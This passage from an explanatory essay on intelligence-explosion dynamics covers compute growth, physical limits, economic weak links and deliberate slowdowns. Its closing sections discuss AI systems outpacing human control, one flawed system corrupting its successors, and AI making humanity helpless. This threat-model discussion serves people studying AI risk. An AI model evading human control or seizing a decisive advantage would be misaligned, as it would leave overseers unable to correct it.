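Here $f_S$, $f_H$ and $f_Y$ are the shares of tasks that AI performs in software research, hardware research and the production of ordinary goods. Each time AI labour doubles, software improves by $r_S f_S$ doublings and chips by $r_H f_H$ doublings. Output rises by about $f_Y$ doublings, and the proceeds buy more chips. If these three terms add up to more than 1, each doubling of AI labour leads to more than one further doubling.

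Suppose that AI does all software research but $r_S$ is only 0.8, too low for software progress to accelerate by itself. If $r_H$ is 4 and AI does 5 percent of the tasks in hardware research and production, the sum is 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.05. This is above 1, so a small amount of automation outside software is enough to make progress accelerate.

The full model has more links and uses past returns to research to set the threshold. If AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share reaches 13 percent. At 8 percent, the economy's steady growth rate has already doubled. Hardware research matters most because its returns have diminished slowly. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

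Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years if software research is fully automated and 5 percent of tasks in the other sectors are automated.

That result depends heavily on how the model combines human and AI work. The model uses the equivalent of an elasticity of substitution of 1, so tasks that only people can do never cap output. If AI does 5 percent of the tasks in chip research, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises research effort by 41 percent, and a trillionfold increase raises it fourfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would raise it by only about 5 percent, and the help from hardware would soon fade.

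The economists accept that such bottlenecks matter, but show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

If the model is only slightly above the threshold, its output may take many decades to reach infinity, even though its growth is explosive throughout. The six-year simulation also ignores the bottlenecks, and the economists list physical constraints on building computing power among the factors that will determine how fast growth actually is. Their result is good evidence that modest automation of hardware research could make the feedback much stronger, but it does little to show that the feedback would deliver enough chips in six years to produce anything resembling a singularity.

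### How quickly chips and power are arriving

The world's AI computing power is already growing very fast, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips matched more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors by January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses.

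But the growth has slowed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

If software stopped improving and computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, 40 percent of the recent pace. At that rate, hardware could keep AI improving for about 28 years before reaching the limit of the 11 orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for chip technology and Earth-based production.

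Most of the recent growth in computing power seems to have come from more chips and more electricity. OpenAI tripled the electrical capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew around fourfold a year, so better chips added only about a third. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of the chips Broadcom supplies for Google's AI systems rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. Because the shipments also shifted to more powerful chips, the computing power they supplied doubled.

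Although a factory takes years to build, output of AI chips can double in nine months, partly because manufacturers can shift more of their existing capacity to them. Once AI chips fill most of the advanced production lines, further growth requires new factories, lithography machines and more of the specialised memory that AI chips need. A shortage of any one of these can leave the others idle.

Electricity sets a similar limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. In 2025, Forethought estimated that AI used between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and might increase its share a hundredfold. If AI's total power use doubled every 10 months, it would grow a hundredfold in about five and a half years. After that, AI's electricity supply could grow only as fast as the world's. New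 power stations and grid connections also need permits and public consent.

Money could also run short. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that AI companies already spend a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. If that share were 2 percent and doubled every year, it would reach 64 percent in five years. Long before then, either spending growth would have to slow or AI would have to make the whole economy grow much faster. The economic loop in the network model assumes the second outcome, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that a shortage of electricity or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could restrict the supply of computing power.

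AI might shorten some of these delays. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as now. They point out that a population of fruit flies, brains included, can double in a day or two, so physics allows things that compute to copy themselves that fast. They add that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and that flexible chips might take longer to make. The comparison also doesn't show how long it would take to get from today's factories to machines that reproduce like flies. If it took thirty years, their eventual speed would make little difference to an explosion this decade.

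### Limits on energy per operation

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures chip technology by the number of calculations a chip can do with one joule of energy. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum cost for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature. At room temperature, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought assumes that each calculation erases about ten bits. Each calculation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, which loses eight bits, and the steps in between lose a few more. This gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule.

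Today's chips reach about 10¹³, so their efficiency could rise by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude (Forethought rounds this down to six). The limit applies only to calculations that erase information, so reversible computing, which avoids erasing it, could conceivably go further.

Current technology will probably stop far short of Landauer's limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, studied CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all modern processors. They split the energy for each calculation into two parts:

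$$E = Q_S N_T + C_L\, \ell\, N V^2$$

The first term is the energy per transistor switch, $Q_S$, multiplied by the number of switches, $N_T$. The second is the energy needed to send signals along wires, which depends on their capacitance per metre, $C_L$, average length, $\ell$, and number, $N$, and on the voltage, $V$. With the most pessimistic values, the wires use about twenty times as much energy as the transistors, so better transistors alone would save little energy.

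Ho and colleagues estimated an even chance that CMOS chips would stop improving before they became about 200 times as efficient as the H100 at 16-bit calculations, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. A 200-fold gain is less than eight doublings, whereas processors have achieved about fifty since the ENIAC computer of 1946. At that average pace, another eight would take about twelve years. AI researchers working ten times as fast could find these improvements in little more than a year, but factories would still have to make the chips.

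Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that, depending on the measure, the steady improvement of chips has either stalled or will soon run into physical limits. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* predicts that transistors will stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, the width of only a few atoms. Chips can still improve in other ways, for example by doing calculations with less precise numbers. Under Ho and colleagues' assumption, switching from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cuts the energy per calculation sixteenfold, but a company can make that switch only once.

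Energy is less of a limit. AI could use about 300,000 times as much power as it does today if its share of the world's electricity grew a hundredfold and solar power on Earth increased the total energy supply 3,000-fold. Collecting all of the sun's output would multiply that by another billion. Even the energy the world used in 2021 would be enough for a training run ten billion times as large as GPT-4's, if CMOS chips reached Ho and colleagues' median estimate of the limit on their energy efficiency.

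The physical limits thus leave room for effective compute to grow by about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 23 years of progress at the recent pace. About half of that growth comes from hardware. Forethought compares every three orders of magnitude to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the total is about eight such steps. This comparison assumes that effective compute will keep bringing the same gains in ability over a range far larger than anyone has tested.

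### Progress in two bursts

If software improvements ran out before AI could improve hardware much, progress might come in two bursts with a slow period between them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls this the bumpy scenario. In it, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude, then slows. Later, improvements in chips and factories start a second explosion, which begins fairly slowly and eventually becomes extremely fast.

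The length of the slow period depends on how quickly computing power grows. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, a further thousandfold increase would take seven and a half years. If AI halved the doubling time, the same increase would take a little under four. A first burst lasting a few months could therefore be followed by a slow period many times as long.

The depth of the slowdown would depend on why software stalled. At a true ceiling, software would contribute almost nothing more, and progress would fall to 40 percent of the recent pace if computing power grew as it does now. If software stalled for lack of experiments, new chips would relieve the shortage. If AI labour is abundant and research effort rises in proportion to experiment compute, then with Forethought's median values ($\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.25$), software settles at 2.4 doublings for every doubling of experiment compute.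 If that compute doubles every nine months, software doubles every 3.75 months, slightly slower than the recent rate of once every three months. Progress between the bursts would then be much like today's.

New hardware can also raise the ceiling on software progress. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect better and more numerous chips to allow new software that is suited to the better designs or needs the larger number of chips. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale supports this. The second burst could therefore improve hardware and also restart software progress that had seemed finished.

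There may be no pause. In the rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip design and construction before software progress slows. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip research accelerates on its own. A full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up over the years until effective compute doubles every few months or faster. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find all three scenarios fairly plausible. They note that few people have thought about strategy for the gradual and bumpy ones, in which vastly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and a large industrial expansion.

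A second burst would also be easier to stop. One company with enough chips might carry out a software explosion by itself, but better chips would require the cooperation of suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would also need mines, power stations and factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think this could favour countries such as China, which can expand their industry quickly. But those countries would still need advanced chips. According to *AI data centers*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

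## From more capable AI to a posthuman era

Effective compute could grow by many more orders of magnitude before chips and energy limit it, but it only measures what goes into an AI system. Whether a posthuman era follows depends on what the system can do and how quickly the rest of the world can change as a result.

### What a millionfold gain would buy

A company can use better software to run more copies of an AI system, run them faster or make them more capable. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a company doing all three at once could turn each tenfold gain in effective compute into three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a rise in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations on the human scale. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and the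 best person is almost five standard deviations above the median.

Greenblatt supposes that when AI takes over AI research, a company can run 20,000 copies of the AI at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the world's tenth-best AI researcher. He supposes that in other kinds of research, these copies start about one standard deviation below the best human. The table applies his rates to gains of different sizes.

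| Gain in effective compute | Number of copies | Speed | Ability in other research, in standard deviations above the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 9 times | 1.6 times | 1.4 |
| 10,000-fold | 80 times | 2.4 times | 3.8 |
| 1 million-fold | 730 times | 3.8 times | 6.2 |
| 100 billion-fold | 180,000 times | 12 times | 12 |

In Forethought's median case, AI gains just under 100-fold before progress starts to slow, just over 10,000-fold in the first year, and 100 billion-fold if it ever reaches the ceiling. Greenblatt's median forecast for the first year is higher, at a millionfold. Rounding 730 up to 1,000, he gets 20 million copies running at 200 times human speed, which could do as much work as 4 billion people.

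Forethought uses the same conversion and says these systems exceed the top human expert in ability by about three times as much as the top expert exceeds a median one. That ratio depends on who counts as a median expert. It is about 2 if, as Greenblatt estimates, the few best researchers at an AI company are about three standard deviations above its median employee. It is only slightly above 1 for a whole profession of two million people.

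The figure of 1.2 standard deviations comes mostly from tests. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams that people also take. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about as much on programming and mathematics contests. Greenblatt gets higher figures from the relationship between brain size and IQ (2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold gain) and from the Go program AlphaGo Zero (2 to 4). He also extrapolated from years of progress. If AI took two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best researchers, five more years' worth of progress would add two and a half times that gain, or about 7.5 standard deviations.

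All these estimates assume that a scale based on differences between people remains meaningful far beyond the best person. Greenblatt also considered a scale based on rank, on which each tenfold gain moves an AI system up twentyfold, say from 1,000th best to 50th. A millionfold gain would then make it as good as the best person from a million Earths. With the same gain on the scale of standard deviations, it would match the best person from about 3 × 10²¹ Earths. Greenblatt thinks rank may work better around the level of the top humans but understates gains above it. For example, he expects that the best Go program anyone could now build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

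### Speed, numbers and intelligence

Ord warns that a measure of AI can go to infinity while other abilities stay where they were. One example is the mean time between failures. A system that gets 99 percent of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9 percent right fails about once in 1,000. At 100 percent, the time between failures is infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks.

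METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Even with an infinite time horizon, a system might be unable to keep learning while in use or to come up with original ideas. Ord also cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On that view, a system that could do every task on a test might still be less intelligent than a person if it needed far more data to learn those tasks.

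In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter showed how easily a choice of scale can produce an explosion. He imagined a chess program whose skill, $I$, rises steadily towards 1, the level of perfect play. Its skill doesn't explode on this scale, but if we measure it as $1/(1-I)$, it rises from 2 at $I = 0.5$ to 1,000 at $I = 0.999$ and reaches infinity at perfect play. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, because each small step makes the program only slightly better.

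Hutter's own measure defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It averages an agent's performance over all environments, giving simpler ones more weight, and produces a score between 0 and 1. Only AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. People might score so low that a climb towards the maximum would look like an intelligence explosion to them, even though a scale with a maximum seems to rule one out. Among agents near the top, a tiny difference in score might also decide who wins. Hutter doubted that people are already close to the maximum, though he couldn't rule it out.

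Hutter also asked whether greater speed amounts to greater intelligence. If a simulated society and its surroundings all ran a thousand times as fast, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world had slowed down. If an AI system sped up but its surroundings didn't, it would have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from limited information. Adding more individuals may not help much either. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter saw no clear sign that decisions get better as more individuals take part.

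*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the computer scientist Toby Walsh's version of Vinge's doubt about the fast-thinking dog, that such a dog would never beat a decent human at chess. This does little to weaken Greenblatt's conversion, which starts with systems as good as leading researchers and attributes only a fourfold gain to speed. Hutter's doubt about numbers matters more. If most of the 20 million copies duplicate each other's work, as Trammell's argument about parallel research suggests they might, the figure of 4 billion workers is a large overestimate. The case for a posthuman era would then depend mainly on the gain in ability, which is harder to measure than the gain in speed or numbers.

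Hutter thought an intelligence explosion was implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even with better algorithms. He offered no estimate, and he wrote before most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues studied. They found that these gains depended heavily on growing hardware, which gives his doubt some support.

The gain in ability might also come mostly in AI research and other work that is easy to check. Greenblatt's evidence comes from exams, contests and games, which have clear answers or winners. If ability in other fields rose only a quarter as fast, AI would still be slightly below the best human after a hundredfold gain, and a millionfold gain would put it less than one standard deviation above, instead of six. AI could then be far better than anyone at designing AI systems but no better than a good human expert at running a company or planning a city.

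Greenblatt adds that greater ability may bring little benefit in some fields. In AI research, the best people get much more out of the same computing power than the median researcher does, so he sees no sign that returns to ability fall off within the human range, though he admits they might fall sharply just beyond it. But an AI system weak in one field might not need that field, because there are often several ways to reach the same goal.

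### The slowest essential task

Even if AI surpassed people at all mental work, the economy would still depend on other things. The economist Charles Jones calls the slowest essential tasks "weak links" because they limit what the whole economy can produce. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links.

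Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this idea into a model of the American economy. They find that since automation began, much of its benefit has come from replacing people, who improve slowly at a given task, with machines that improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti represent weak links by an elasticity of substitution between tasks of less than 1, the same condition that caps research effort when experiment compute is fixed. Suppose AI does unlimited work, free of charge, on tasks that make up a share $s$ of today's costs, while the amount of work on all other tasks stays the same. With an elasticity of $\sigma$, output rises by a factor of

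$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)} .$$

| Share of tasks that AI does without limit | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 | Output if it is 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10 billion times |

If software accounts for 2 percent of costs and the elasticity is 0.5, unlimited free software makes the economy only 2 percent larger. The figures rise if people move to the tasks that remain. If AI takes over half of all tasks, for instance, twice as many workers might do the other half, so output would quadruple instead of doubling. The elasticity makes a far greater difference, and nobody has measured it in an economy where some kinds of work are almost free. The second column fits Jones's view that large gains come late, but in the third column automating half the economy would already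 transform it.

Forecasts based on weak links have been modest. According to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an early version of Jones and Tonetti's paper had output 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. In the paper's fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the economy is growing by 13 percent a year by 2040, enough to double in under six years. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

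These forecasts don't depend on AI progress stalling. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones readily accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. His argument is about how long highly capable AI would take to change civilization, so an intelligence explosion could happen just as its advocates expect and still leave ordinary life much the same for years.

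Weak links offer less protection against disaster. Jones points out that breaking one link in a chain can do great damage, so AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A posthuman era might therefore require much less automation if it began because AI had made humanity helpless, as Bostrom fears, than if AI had to rebuild the economy first.

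### Waiting for the physical world

A system that thinks at 200 times human speed does 200 years of human thinking in a year. A medical trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years, during which the system would do 400 years of human thinking. This is a practical example of Hutter's point about limited information, because speeding up the thinker has the same effect as slowing down the world it learns from.

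Forethought predicts a century of technological progress in a few years, which shows how tight this constraint could be. To fit a hundred years of work into four, AI would have to eliminate 96 percent of the time it now takes, including time spent waiting for experiments to finish and concrete to set. Much of the waiting is avoidable. AI researchers could run many tests at once, replace some with simulations and skip those that tell them little. People can also remove delays they create themselves. For example, Forethought recommends removing bureaucracy that makes advanced AI needlessly difficult to use in government.

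The main reply to Jones is that AI could take over the physical work too, as it does in the full-stack explosion that Davidson and colleagues describe. If machines can do every job involved in making more machines, the supply of workers no longer limits growth. The growth rate then depends on three quantities:

$$g = \frac{s}{v} - d$$

In this standard equation, $s$ is the share of output that the economy invests in new machines and buildings, $v$ is the value of the existing ones in years of output, and $d$ is the fraction of them that wears out each year. Suppose $v$ is 3, half of all output is invested and 5 percent of the stock wears out each year. The economy then grows by about 12 percent a year and doubles roughly every six years. Better robots could make the same goods with less equipment. If that reduced $v$ to 1, growth would rise to 45 percent a year and the economy would double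 in less than two years. A thousandfold expansion would take about 19 years instead of 63.

Full automation alone may therefore produce growth much like that in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Much faster growth requires machines that can reproduce themselves quickly, and more capable AI could make the greatest difference there. Greenblatt thinks, though he says he is very uncertain, that the systems produced by a millionfold gain would have about an even chance of achieving, within a year, technology as transformative as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble products atom by atom. Without such a breakthrough, robots would have to start with today's mines, factories and power stations, and the first few doublings would probably be the slowest.

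The reply also assumes that AI and robots can do every essential task, but Jones expects it to be a long time before they can. Both sides can agree that growth would be fast once machines had taken over the last weak links, but they disagree about how soon that will happen. An intelligence explosion could speed this up by making AI better at designing robots.

### Explosions that stop short

IEET's 2011 essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* discusses how big, long and fast an intelligence explosion must be to count as one. Its answer begins with Good's idea, which was more about how an explosion starts than how far it goes. Many explosions that fit his idea would be partial, and the table shows what several would achieve before stopping. The table uses Greenblatt's conversion where ability spreads to other fields.

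| How far the explosion gets | AI surpasses the best people at AI research | AI surpasses the best people at all mental work | AI remakes civilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains stay confined to AI research and similar work | Yes | No | No |
| Hundredfold gain, spread across fields | Yes | Narrowly | No, but it could begin to |
| Millionfold gain, spread across fields | Yes | Yes, by a wide margin | Only if it also finds much faster ways to build things |
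| Robots take over industry too | Yes | Yes | Yes, if industry doubles enough times |

The second row of this table is less certain than it looks, because a hundredfold gain puts AI only 1.4 standard deviations above the best human. If AI learned more slowly than Greenblatt assumes in just a few fields, it would not surpass people at everything. After a millionfold gain, AI could be much weaker in some fields than in others and still surpass people in all of them.

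An intelligence explosion that stops short can still lead to a posthuman era later. If one ended after a 10,000-fold gain and software never improved again, but computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, AI would reach the millionfold mark about five years later. This assumes extra computing power adds as much ability as better software did, which is roughly what the idea of effective compute implies.

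AI could also change the world without improving any further, because the systems an explosion left behind would keep working. An economy growing 13 percent a year becomes a hundred times as large in 38 years, and one growing 30 percent a year does so in less than 18. An economy that size would not be posthuman if people with better tools ran it, but if AI systems did most of the research, made most of the investment decisions and operated most of the factories, they might come to shape civilization long after the explosion had ended. Growth would still have to continue for decades, so Thorstad's demand for evidence that it would be sustained applies to this slower route too.

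Change can be rapid without accelerating. Ord observes that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers that people associate with an intelligence explosion.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies or governments might also stop an explosion deliberately. According to Ord, they might want to because rapid self-improvement could outpace safety research and society's ability to respond, allow one badly designed system to corrupt all its successors, and turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage. They could monitor development carefully, keep people in meaningful control, ban certain kinds of self-improvement, or impose pauses and speed limits. But a company or country that slows down may lose its lead to one that doesn't, and any delay postpones the medicines and other benefits that faster research might bring. Hutter thought it very difficult, though not impossible,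 to resist technology and market forces, and compared the problem to the slow progress in climate talks. Even so, like Chalmers, he considered a lack of will to continue the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, though not very likely in itself.

The effect of a slowdown depends on its form. A six-month pause would delay progress by six months, but AI could still reach the same level afterwards. A limit on how fast effective compute can grow would have a longer-lasting effect. Effective compute now grows tenfold a year, or about 21 percent a month, so limiting growth to 21 percent a month would allow today's pace but prevent an explosion. At 10 percent a month, a millionfold gain would take 12 years instead of the one year Greenblatt expects.

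Timing also matters because people may lose the ability to intervene. Greenblatt thinks methods like today's would probably fail to control AI systems that are six standard deviations above the best human and run at the speed and scale he describes. If the systems were only four standard deviations above the best human, and their speed and numbers were strictly limited, people might just barely keep control by checking much of the systems' work themselves. By his conversion, AI would reach that level after a gain of a little over 10,000-fold, less than a year into the explosion he expects.
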